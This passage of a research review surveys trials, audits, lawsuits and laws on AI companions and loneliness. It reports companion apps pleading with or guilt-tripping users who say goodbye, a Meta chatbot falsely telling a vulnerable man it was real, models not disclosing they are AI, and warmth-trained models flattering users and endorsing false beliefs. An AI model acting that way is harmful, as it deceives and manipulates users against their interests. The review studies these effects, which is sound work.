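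Shah and Murphy-Reuter argue that young children develop through back-and-forth exchanges with their caregivers, and that human relationships involve friction. A friend gets tired, takes offence and wants a turn, so a child has to notice what the friend needs and make up after a quarrel. A chatbot can disagree, but it has no needs for the child to consider. If it takes up time the child would have spent with people, the child gets less practice at these skills.

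This is plausible, but each step needs evidence. Nobody knows how much of the time children spend with AI toys would otherwise go to people and how much to television. Children may also turn a toy's shortcomings into a game with each other, as the two boys did when they pretended to arrest theirs. The value of pretend play is also uncertain. Oh and colleagues cite a review of 34 studies in which children who did more or better pretend play were more socially competent. But they add that Angeline Lillard and colleagues doubted that the evidence showed pretend play was the cause.

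Surveys of opinion can't settle how talking toys and voice assistants affect children, because opinions differ. Early-years professionals in *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?* feared the toys' unknown effects, though some saw a possible role for them in language learning. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey, 61% of parents thought that voice assistants improved their child's ability to connect with others. Neither group had measured children's social skills before and after they used the technology.

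The same laboratory reviewed more than 30 policy papers and reports on children and AI published between 2020 and 2025. Only 5.26% dealt with relationships and attachment, which would be two out of 38.

Research on children most lacks long-term studies. The workshop lasted two weeks, the children with the Curio toys took part in two sessions, and the adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about 15 minutes on a survey. Researchers have followed adult users of Character.AI for a year, but no published study appears to have followed young children with an AI toy for that long. In a useful study, researchers would give some families an AI toy and others an ordinary one, then return a year later to see which toys the children still played with and how much time they spent with friends. The Children's Digital Media Center found that young children do drop their favourite screen characters,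 but those characters could not ask a particular child to keep playing.

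## Randomised trials of what AI companionship does to people

Nobody appears to have run that experiment with children, but researchers have run several like it with adults. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose who talks to the chatbot. If the groups are large enough, they start out about equally lonely, so a difference between them at the end probably comes from the chatbot.

However, a trial only measures an effect relative to what the comparison group did. In these trials, the comparison groups did anything from watching videos to texting a classmate, and several of the disagreements between trials stem partly from these differences.

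### Relief straight after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to an AI companion, talking to the same kind of chatbot believing it was human, talking to a real person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing. They rated their loneliness before and after. The companion reduced loneliness about as much as the real person, and more than the videos. It also reduced loneliness more than people had predicted.

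In a second experiment, which lasted a week, the companion relieved loneliness throughout. But De Freitas points out in the later review that the benefit did not build up from one session to the next. Users felt better after each conversation, then needed another the next day to get the same effect.

To find out why people felt better, the researchers compared the companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a chatbot that could do only a few basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. The researchers also checked whether asking about loneliness beforehand had hinted at the answer they wanted. The companion still did better when they asked only afterwards.

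This is good evidence for short-term comfort, and more direct than the Buffalo experiments on television. It can't show whether companions replace friends, because 15 minutes is too short for anyone's social life to change.

A six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues, which De Freitas co-wrote and describes in the review, found longer-lasting benefits. College students given a wellness-oriented AI companion became less lonely, and their emotional and general wellbeing improved, compared with students given nothing. But people who receive something meant to help them often report that it helped, so a fairer test would give the comparison group something to do as well.

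### A classmate, a chatbot or a diary

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues ran a randomised trial at the University of British Columbia with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, and the rest wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The students answered a standard loneliness questionnaire before the trial and on day 15, according to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

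Loneliness fell by about 9% among the students who texted a classmate. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that it fell by about 2% both among those who talked to Sam, the chatbot, and among those who kept the diary. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, but this comfort did not make them less lonely two weeks later. Research on media figures predicts the same pattern.

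Sam did worse than the human partners even though the researchers' analysis of the messages found that it expressed more empathy than they did. The students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because the researchers did not assign anyone to give more or less support.

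Another, simpler explanation is that the trial compared the chatbot with a new acquaintance on the same campus, and not just with a human who sends texts. A classmate can save someone a seat in a lecture or invite them to a party, and a third of the paired students exchanged contact details at the end. The pairs had also met briefly in person before they started texting, and *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) lists this among the caveats. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, which left little loneliness for the chatbot to reduce. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, thinks companions might do more for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have no campus full of potential friends.

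### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 Americans either to chat with Replika, a commercial companion, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a measure of satisfaction with friends, family and community) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

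Fewer than 80 people in each group completed the trial, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation, which is a large effect for 10 minutes a day. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm, so the result offers only limited reassurance to anyone who fears that companions replace friends.

One difference did appear after one and two weeks, when the Replika users were more likely to say that they wanted company, support or someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). By day 21 the difference had disappeared. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, but the questions didn't specify people, so someone who wanted to talk to Replika could have given the same answers.

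The trial also tested which participants saw a mind in Replika. Anthropomorphism had almost no correlation with loneliness at the start (0.03), which fits the survey of 885 Americans, but it had a correlation of 0.40 with wanting company at that moment. A passing wish for company may therefore matter more than lasting loneliness, which is consistent with Epley's theory.

People who saw more humanlike qualities in Replika also thought that it had affected their relationships more (correlation 0.52), mostly for the better. Their social health scores, however, were unrelated to how humanlike they found it. People who anthropomorphised the word games also thought that the games had affected their relationships more (0.33). Word games probably have little effect on relationships, so some participants may simply give high ratings to everything. The trial measured perceived effects on relationships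 instead of closeness to Replika, so it offers only indirect support for the prediction that people bond more with a companion when they see more of a mind in it.

An earlier five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, measured attachment itself. The researchers encouraged 89 people to talk to a chatbot about personal matters every day, while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they increasingly said they liked spending time with other people. Participants who found the chatbot more humanlike tended to be more attached to it, but the trial did not randomise how humanlike it was.

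### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a larger trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. This made nine groups, all of which used AI.

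On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without ChatGPT, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either change or whether something else did, such as the season or the holidays.

The randomised comparisons were between styles of use, and the effects given here are all small. At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely at the end than people who typed, with coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. They were also less emotionally dependent on it (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned personal topics ended up lonelier than people who chose their own (0.03), but less dependent (−0.06).

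The expressive voice went with the least dependence, which is unexpected because a voice is one of the features that make people see a mind in a machine. This result may partly come from how the researchers adjusted for time. People typed for 4.4 minutes a day on average but talked to the expressive voice for 6.2, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen, even though that was a typical time for talking. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time could therefore make typing look worse than it is.

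The most quoted finding is that heavier users were lonelier (0.03), socialised less (−0.05) and depended more on the chatbot (0.10). The trial assigned voices at random, but participants chose how long to talk, so this correlation is no better evidence of causation than the surveys of existing users.

### A model that seeks a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran the trial that most directly tests a design choice. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a bond with the user. At one extreme, the chatbot was warm and funny, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed interest in the user. At the other, it was cold and formal.

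They did this by changing the model's internal workings instead of giving it written instructions. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, as it writes. From thousands of pairs of friendly and distant replies, the researchers learned a list of numbers, *v*, that shifts the activations towards those that produce friendly replies. They added *λv* to the activations while the model was running, with the multiplier *λ* setting the dose. A positive *λ* makes the model reply as if it were seeking a relationship, a negative *λ* makes it reply as if it were avoiding one, and zero leaves it unchanged. Users can't easily undo this by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they often can with written instructions.

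The main trial included 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each of them to one of five doses from −1 to 1, to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

The table compares people who used a relationship-seeking model with people who used a relationship-avoiding one. The differences are points on a scale from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows.

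| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Found the chatbot engaging | +7.4 |
| Found it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Felt understood by it | +10.3 |
| Felt sad when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Thought that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Believed that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
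| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

This trial is the best evidence so far that humanlike behaviour causes people both to see more of a mind in a chatbot and to feel closer to it. Earlier studies mostly found only that the two go together. The trial can't show that seeing a mind creates the bond, because the steering changed many things at once. In separate tests, it also made the model much more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree with users, so some people may have felt close to the chatbot because it kept agreeing with them.

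Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5 and fell at 1, perhaps because people disliked a machine that gushed or claimed to have a past. The typical model released in 2025 behaved like a dose of about 0.28, so an ordinary chatbot was already part of the way to the most appealing setting. Memory, which companion apps advertise, mostly made no difference.

### Wanting a companion and benefiting from one

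Kirk and colleagues measured liking, wanting and benefit, which usually occur together but can occur separately. Research on addiction distinguishes liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. For example, someone may open a social media app forty times a day while enjoying it less than they used to and gaining nothing from it. People can also enjoy and want something that does nothing for their wellbeing.

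In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking model 11 points more engaging than the distant one. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the relationship-seeking model less engaging and the distant one more engaging. They also felt less understood over time. But sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking model. The wish for future AI companionship was also stronger after a month with that model, but not after a single session.

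Talking to the relationship-seeking model put people in a slightly better mood (by 2.5 points), but this advantage shrank over the month. Talking to the model didn't change their emotional health, and the trial was large enough to rule out an average effect of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy.

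So participants' desire to use the chatbot diverged slightly from its benefit to them. The warm model was still more engaging on the last day, and participants had not come to dislike it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose both the chatbot and a paid daily routine that nearly all of them said they had enjoyed.

The researchers also sorted participants by their individual trends and found that 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They call this a sign of dependency forming, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one. If they sorted only by whether each trend went up or down, small changes in a person's answers could put them in this group. People can also want something more and like it less without being dependent on it.

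People's behaviour after a trial is a better test of wanting than their reported feelings. Four weeks after the trial by Guingrich and Graziano ended, 22% of the Replika group reported still using it, while 62% of the other group had carried on with the word games. Very few of the students who had talked to Sam continued voluntarily. Kirk and colleagues gave participants one chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% did, and the odds of doing so were about twice those after a single session. But people with a relationship-seeking model were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with a distant one. A month with a companion seems to make people more willing to say that they want one, but there is little sign yet that it makes them hard to separate.

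### Two weeks without AI

The newest trial reverses the usual design by taking AI away from people who already use it. In the summer of 2026, Zhao and colleagues asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, half of them for 14 days and half for only one. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites and checked for new ChatGPT messages on any device.

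Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th, a change most people wouldn't notice. The group also saw people in person more often (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt they had more social support (by 0.10). Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and wider wellbeing did not change.

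The people who gave up ChatGPT had mainly used it as a tool, not a companion. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had started asking relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of asking ChatGPT. Even practical questions like these may give people a reason to talk to each other.

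This contradicts the prediction that AI adds to human contact without replacing it, at least for practical use. An AI companion can usually answer practical questions too, so it might displace people both as friends and as sources of help.

The result is uncertain. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have guessed that the researchers expected their social lives to improve. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, who stood to earn a much larger bonus. The main result held when the researchers corrected for this difference in dropout. When asked to describe their social interactions over the two weeks, 42% reported improvements and 42% reported little or no change.

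People with older ChatGPT accounts gained more from the break, but people who used ChatGPT for more minutes a day did not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines, so they get out of the habit of asking each other. If AI were only using up time that people would otherwise spend with friends, heavy users should have gained most.

### Why the trials disagree

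The table shows how each trial bears on three of the predictions from earlier research.

| Trial | Comfort in the short term | Adds to human contact | More mind, stronger bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Supports | Can't test | Can't test |
| Li and colleagues | Supports | Can't test | Can't test |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Can't test, since it measured loneliness weekly | Weak support, from a small sample | Weak support |
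| Fang and colleagues | Can't test without an AI-free group | Can't test | Can't test, though the voice results are a puzzle |
| Kirk and colleagues | Supports, with a benefit that fades | Can't test without an AI-free group | Supports |
| Zhao and colleagues | Can't test | Contradicts, for practical use | Can't test |

Some of the conflict between findings comes from differences in the comparison groups. A chatbot can relieve loneliness better than YouTube but less well than a classmate. Whether a companion is good for someone therefore depends partly on what they would do otherwise, which differs between a student in a hall of residence and a widower who lives alone.

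The trials also used "loneliness" to mean different things. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues tracked how lonely people felt around a conversation, while Li's questionnaire asked about loneliness more generally. As with favourite television programmes, people can feel less lonely in the moment without becoming less lonely in general, so the trials' findings are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Chatbots reliably reduce loneliness in the moment, but nobody has shown that they reduce lasting loneliness, except in the trial with no alternative activity.

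These trials may also have been too short, and the doses too small, to show effects that take time to appear. None lasted longer than six weeks, and most asked for only 5 to 10 minutes a day. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes a day, while some Replika users talk to their companions for hours. If AI companions cause harm by replacing evenings with friends, that harm would not show up in people who used one for only five minutes a day.

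AI models change faster than researchers can publish. The MIT and OpenAI trial used GPT-4o, which has since been withdrawn, Li's team used the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Kirk's used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models even then. Today's models are much more capable, so people may feel better understood by them or tire of them less quickly. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Findings about people, such as how they get used to constant warmth, will probably hold up longer than measurements of how engaging one chatbot was.

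The most serious limitation is that almost nobody in these trials had chosen a companion. In Fang and colleagues' sample, 72% had never used a companion chatbot. People may soon lose interest in a companion they were assigned, which could explain why so few of the Replika group carried on. An average effect of zero among such people is compatible with real benefits or harms for the minority who become attached. Zhang and colleagues followed people who had chosen their chatbots, but without randomisation.

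Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking established users of Replika or Character.AI to stop for two weeks, as Zhao and colleagues did with users of ChatGPT. But that trial accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The most attached users of a companion would probably refuse, and those who agreed might grieve, so an ethics committee would want good reasons to approve it. A gentler trial could let users keep the companion and randomly vary one feature, such as whether it sends messages first.

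## Product audits, court cases and the design choices they implicate

Companion companies could run such a trial on their own users, but outside researchers usually have to send messages to a chatbot and classify its replies. They call this an audit when they test products on sale, and a benchmark when they send the same set of messages to many models. Either method can show how a chatbot behaves, but separate evidence is needed to show how that behaviour affects people, and there is little of it for most design choices.

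### Pleading with users who say goodbye

The best evidence concerns what a companion says when its user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with each companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out." Two of them sorted 200 replies from each app, looking for attempts to keep the user talking.

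On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion. Others described physically stopping the user, for example by grabbing an arm.

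The paper calls these "real farewells", although software wrote the user's side of the conversation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random from popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will give jealous replies. Some of the replies may therefore reflect the stories users enjoy more than any plan to keep users online. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or from how the models learn.

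To test whether such replies work, the researchers built their own chatbot, Jessie, and had 1,161 American adults talk to it for 15 minutes. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave at once or stay up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes them a peaceful day (neutral) | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
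| Says there is one more thing to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabs their arm and says they aren't going | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Asks whether they are leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Says it needs them and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, which is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply wrote almost nothing more. The most effective reply kept people about 80 seconds longer. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many stayed just long enough to be polite, including one who reassured the chatbot and added, "You take care of yourself too."

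Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages that the other replies provoked. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. Grabbing and begging raised the average from 46 out of 100 to 74 and 70 respectively, but with the "one more thing" reply the average was 43. Customers may therefore stop using an app over the crudest tactics without noticing the most effective one.

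These experiments measured a real but small harm, the time people spent in a conversation after deciding to end it. They did not measure dependence, because nobody used Jessie for more than one session.

### Simulated distress and the wish to give care

A companion's claim to be hurt may affect people more if they already care about it. Attachment theory distinguishes the urge to seek comfort from the urge to comfort someone who seems distressed. De Freitas argues in the 2026 review that a companion that simulates distress at a goodbye triggers both urges. Users who leave give up a source of comfort and seem to abandon someone in need. The companion might also displace other people by receiving care that the user would have given them. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets may be especially susceptible.

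The experiment with Jessie gives this theory little support. Begging kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of the effects. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and the theory is about attached users. It predicts that pleading will work better on attached users, and that those who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people. Nobody appears to have tested either prediction. The "one more thing" reply worked as well after five minutes as after 15, but it appeals to people's curiosity rather than their care for the companion.

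Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, list 18 traits that might do harm, including a tendency to arouse protectiveness. They gathered the traits from reported incidents, expert discussions and science fiction. They analysed four in detail, linking each to possible causes, such as training a companion to maximise engagement, and to possible harms, such as reduced autonomy. By their definition, a companion harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The framework helps researchers decide what to test, but it is not evidence that the harms occur, and Knox and colleagues describe many of the links as speculative.

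### Claims to have feelings or to be human

Kaffee and colleagues built a benchmark, INTIMA, from themes they had found in Reddit posts. They used three language models to write 368 messages in which a user expresses, for example, love, loneliness or gratitude. They then sent each message to four other models from 2025 and had another model, Qwen-3, rate the replies. The ratings covered traits that reinforce companionship, such as talking like a person, agreeing too readily or trying to prolong the chat, and traits that maintain boundaries, such as declining a human role or directing the user to other people.

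Reinforcing traits were more common than boundaries in all four models, most of all in Google's Gemma-3 and least in Microsoft's Phi-4. When a user wrote that the chatbot was the only one who truly understood them, Gemma-3 replied, "That means *so* much to me." Phi-4 replied that it was glad the user felt supported and mentioned professional counsellors.

Kaffee and colleagues report more mixed results than their conclusion that models' boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. Anthropic's Claude-4 was the most likely to resist a human role in conversations about love or friendship, but when users disclosed distress it set few boundaries, fewer than OpenAI's o3-mini. The scoring is also debatable, because they criticise Claude-4 for telling an anxious user that "it's completely okay to not be okay right now", which many people would consider kind.

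*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, tested 26 models on 969 opening messages that are closer to what people really send. A third came directly from ChatGPT users, and the rest were rewritten from such messages. Another model checked the replies against a design code that the researchers drew up with advice from psychologists, safety staff and some lawyers involved in suits against chatbot companies.

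The models failed to disclose that they were AI in 63% of checks where users seemed to be treating the chatbot as a real person. Even the two best models overall, xAI's Grok-4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, failed more than half of these checks. But the researchers had kept only checks that at least one of three older models failed, so these failure rates apply to difficult cases, not ordinary conversations. Failing to volunteer that it is an AI is also less serious than a chatbot claiming to be human. Huang and colleagues say that a violation marks a behaviour linked to risk, not a demonstrated harm.

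Researchers disagree on whether chatbots are becoming more intimate. UC Davis' *Considering the Dangers as Artificial Intelligence Gets Smarter, More Rapidly Adopted* describes an audit of 59 chatbots by the communication professor Martin Hilbert and five students. They found that expressions of intimacy, such as self-disclosure and emotion, had been "skyrocketing". The article gives no figures for the increase, but its direction matches the rise in relationship-seeking that Kirk and colleagues found in models released up to 2025.

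Some newer models fail fewer of the checks in EUDAIMONIA. xAI's Grok-3 failed 67.3% of them, and 19 months later Grok-4.7 failed 13.8%. Three versions of Claude Opus released in 2026 all failed around 30%, while the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models stayed near 60%. These tests cover a model's default behavior, though, and a company can give the same model a different persona. Knox and colleagues note that xAI also released a flirtatious companion in its Grok app that pushed sexually explicit role-play.

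Among the design choices discussed here, a humanlike manner has the best evidence of an effect on attachment, because Kirk and colleagues varied it at random. However, they found no average change in emotional health.

### Constant agreement

Imaginary companions argue with the children who invent them, but chatbots tend to agree with their users. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to reply more warmly and tested them on tasks where a mistake could do harm. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They gave bad medical advice and promoted conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad.

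The study measured models and did not follow anyone who acted on their advice. The danger is still clearer than with most design choices, because a wrong answer about medicine can injure someone who trusts it. People attached to a companion may be at greater risk because they consult it when they are upset.

De Freitas would keep validation as a feature that supports secure attachment. That is reasonable if a companion can acknowledge that a user feels betrayed without agreeing that the user's sister is plotting against them. The warm models in this experiment were worse at making this distinction. Developers have had similar trouble. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

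### Memory, availability and prompts to return

The evidence that a chatbot's memory strengthens a user's bond with it is weak. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory mostly made no difference, and people were comfortable sharing personal information whichever version of the chatbot they had, with an average score of 68 out of 100. *Tailored to you* (2026) found that, over repeated conversations, people whose chatbot remembered them did not report confiding more, but a count of the personal details in their conversations suggested that they may have revealed more. If that holds up, users could be giving away more than they realise.

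The argument against giving AI companions memory and a stable personality rests more on users' accounts than on experiments. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting teenagers delete a companion's memories, start again or leave "without guilt or emotional pressure".

Constant availability is harder to test because almost every chatbot has it. Knox and colleagues discuss a related trait, the lack of any natural end to the relationship. They quote a Replika user who had begun to worry about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it: "I care what happens to my friend." Children usually stop playing with an invisible friend without having to plan for what happens to it.

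Companies could write an ending into an AI companion's story. Knox and colleagues point out that Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, upset children by dying of neglect, but some well-raised ones found a partner and moved away. An AI companion could leave in a similar way, though its user might object strongly.

Prompts to return include notifications, reminders and messages that a companion sends first. The design code behind the EUDAIMONIA benchmark opposes excessive notifications, but the benchmark doesn't cover them because it evaluates single replies. No published trial appears to have measured how such prompts affect users of AI companions, so the claim that they create dependence still rests on argument rather than trial evidence.

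### Changing or closing a character

The grief that follows sudden updates is well documented, but users may be wrong about what has changed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult conversations. Users had complained that the newer models lacked empathy, but all three scored the same on empathy, and the newer ones were better at recognising when someone was in danger. A company can make a companion safer and still upset the people attached to it, which is a reason to give them notice and time to adjust, but not to forbid changes.

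Users' distress also depends on how they understand the loss. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, people who wrote about the companion as a person and thought it was gone for good described intense grief, while those who wrote about it more like software were mostly frustrated with the service.

A company may be unable to end users' relationships with its characters gently. Character.AI, which had struggled to earn money and faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, went bankrupt in October 2026, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. On 4 November, a court approved rules for bidding on the company's assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer might keep the characters, change them or close the service, and users have little say in the decision.

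### Charging for closeness

Loughborough University's *The ‘illusion’ of social AI* describes an argument that companies deliberately cultivate an illusion of friendship to increase engagement and revenue. Hilbert suggests another motive, that companies make chatbots intimate to collect more data. Both are plausible, but neither source includes measurements of what companies intended.

The goodbye audit offers an indirect test. Flourish, which belonged to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras at the time, never sent users pleading messages. The other five apps all sold extras, and all sent such messages. With only one exception, we can't tell whether Flourish's business model or its focus on wellness made the difference. Advertising doesn't explain the pattern, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts, yet two of them had the highest rates of manipulation among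 the five and the third had the lowest.

There is even less evidence on whether charging for intimacy harms users. Researchers could compare people who have to pay for a romantic mode with people who get it free, to see whether having to pay makes them spend more or stay longer than they intended.

### What court cases and press reports establish

In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had had cognitive difficulties since a stroke. He had been messaging "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character. In the messages his family shared with Reuters, the chatbot repeatedly told him that it was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to the city and died of his injuries a few days later.

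The messages show that a large company's product falsely told a vulnerable man that it was a real person. They also explain why he set out, although the fall was an accident. A notice at the top of the chat labeled the messages as AI-generated, but the character's first few texts pushed it off the screen. One case can't show how often Meta's characters made such claims or how many people believed them.

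Internal documents can show what a company was willing to permit, whereas an audit transcript alone might show only a malfunction. Knox and colleagues note that Reuters obtained Meta rules that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said it had removed those passages.

The best-known suit against Character.AI began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become dependent on Character.AI's chatbots, and that they had presented themselves as a real person, a therapist and a lover. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether they were true. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no trial decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

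McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports on another family, in Colorado, whose daughter began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. The order of events is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the chatbots caused her death. A child may turn to a chatbot because she is already in distress, and the chatbot may then help, have no effect or make things worse.

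In *Raine v. OpenAI*, parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their teenage son's suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility. As Huang and colleagues summarise the complaint, he first used ChatGPT for homework and later began to confide in it. This account of how the relationship began is credible because many adults drift into using a chatbot as a companion in a similar way, but the case does not show how often such relationships end badly.

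Legal complaints quote excerpts chosen by lawyers, and we cannot tell from them how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. Even so, a handful of cases is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. One authentic transcript can disprove a company's claim that its product never encourages self-harm or never claims to be human.

### Which design choices the law covers

Current laws deal mainly with disclosure and with users in crisis. The table gives the position in December 2026.

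| Rule | Main requirements for companions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; have a plan for suicidal users; remind known minors every three hours and shield them from sexual content | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's companion law | Tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and every three hours; have a plan for suicidal users | In force since November 2025 |
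| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | In force since August 2026 |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | No services that lead to emotional dependence | In force since July 2026 |
| US federal bills | Various protections for children | Proposed |

An early version of California's SB 243 would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that restriction. UC Davis reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 but vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were incapable of causing certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

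The draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further in regulating design. They required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and barred companies from obstructing users who want to leave. The second rule would apply directly to a companion that pleads when a user says goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues argue that such pleading also fits the definitions of manipulative design already used by the US Federal Trade Commission and the EU AI Act. This is their interpretation of the law, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

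In Congress, the SAFE KIDS Act would address children's "unhealthy emotional dependence" on chatbots, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another bill that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children. A Senate committee has advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots, but Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that they conflict with a House package that several senators consider "toothless". None of these proposals appears to have become law.

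States have been more active, with nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Virginia's legislature sent two such bills for study, and the resulting report, JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), recommends regulating design features rather than content. That approach would fit the evidence on goodbyes, since a rule could forbid chatbots from pleading with departing users without limiting what people may discuss. But few of the laws in the table address flattery, paid intimacy or sudden changes to a character.

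### Whether reminders work

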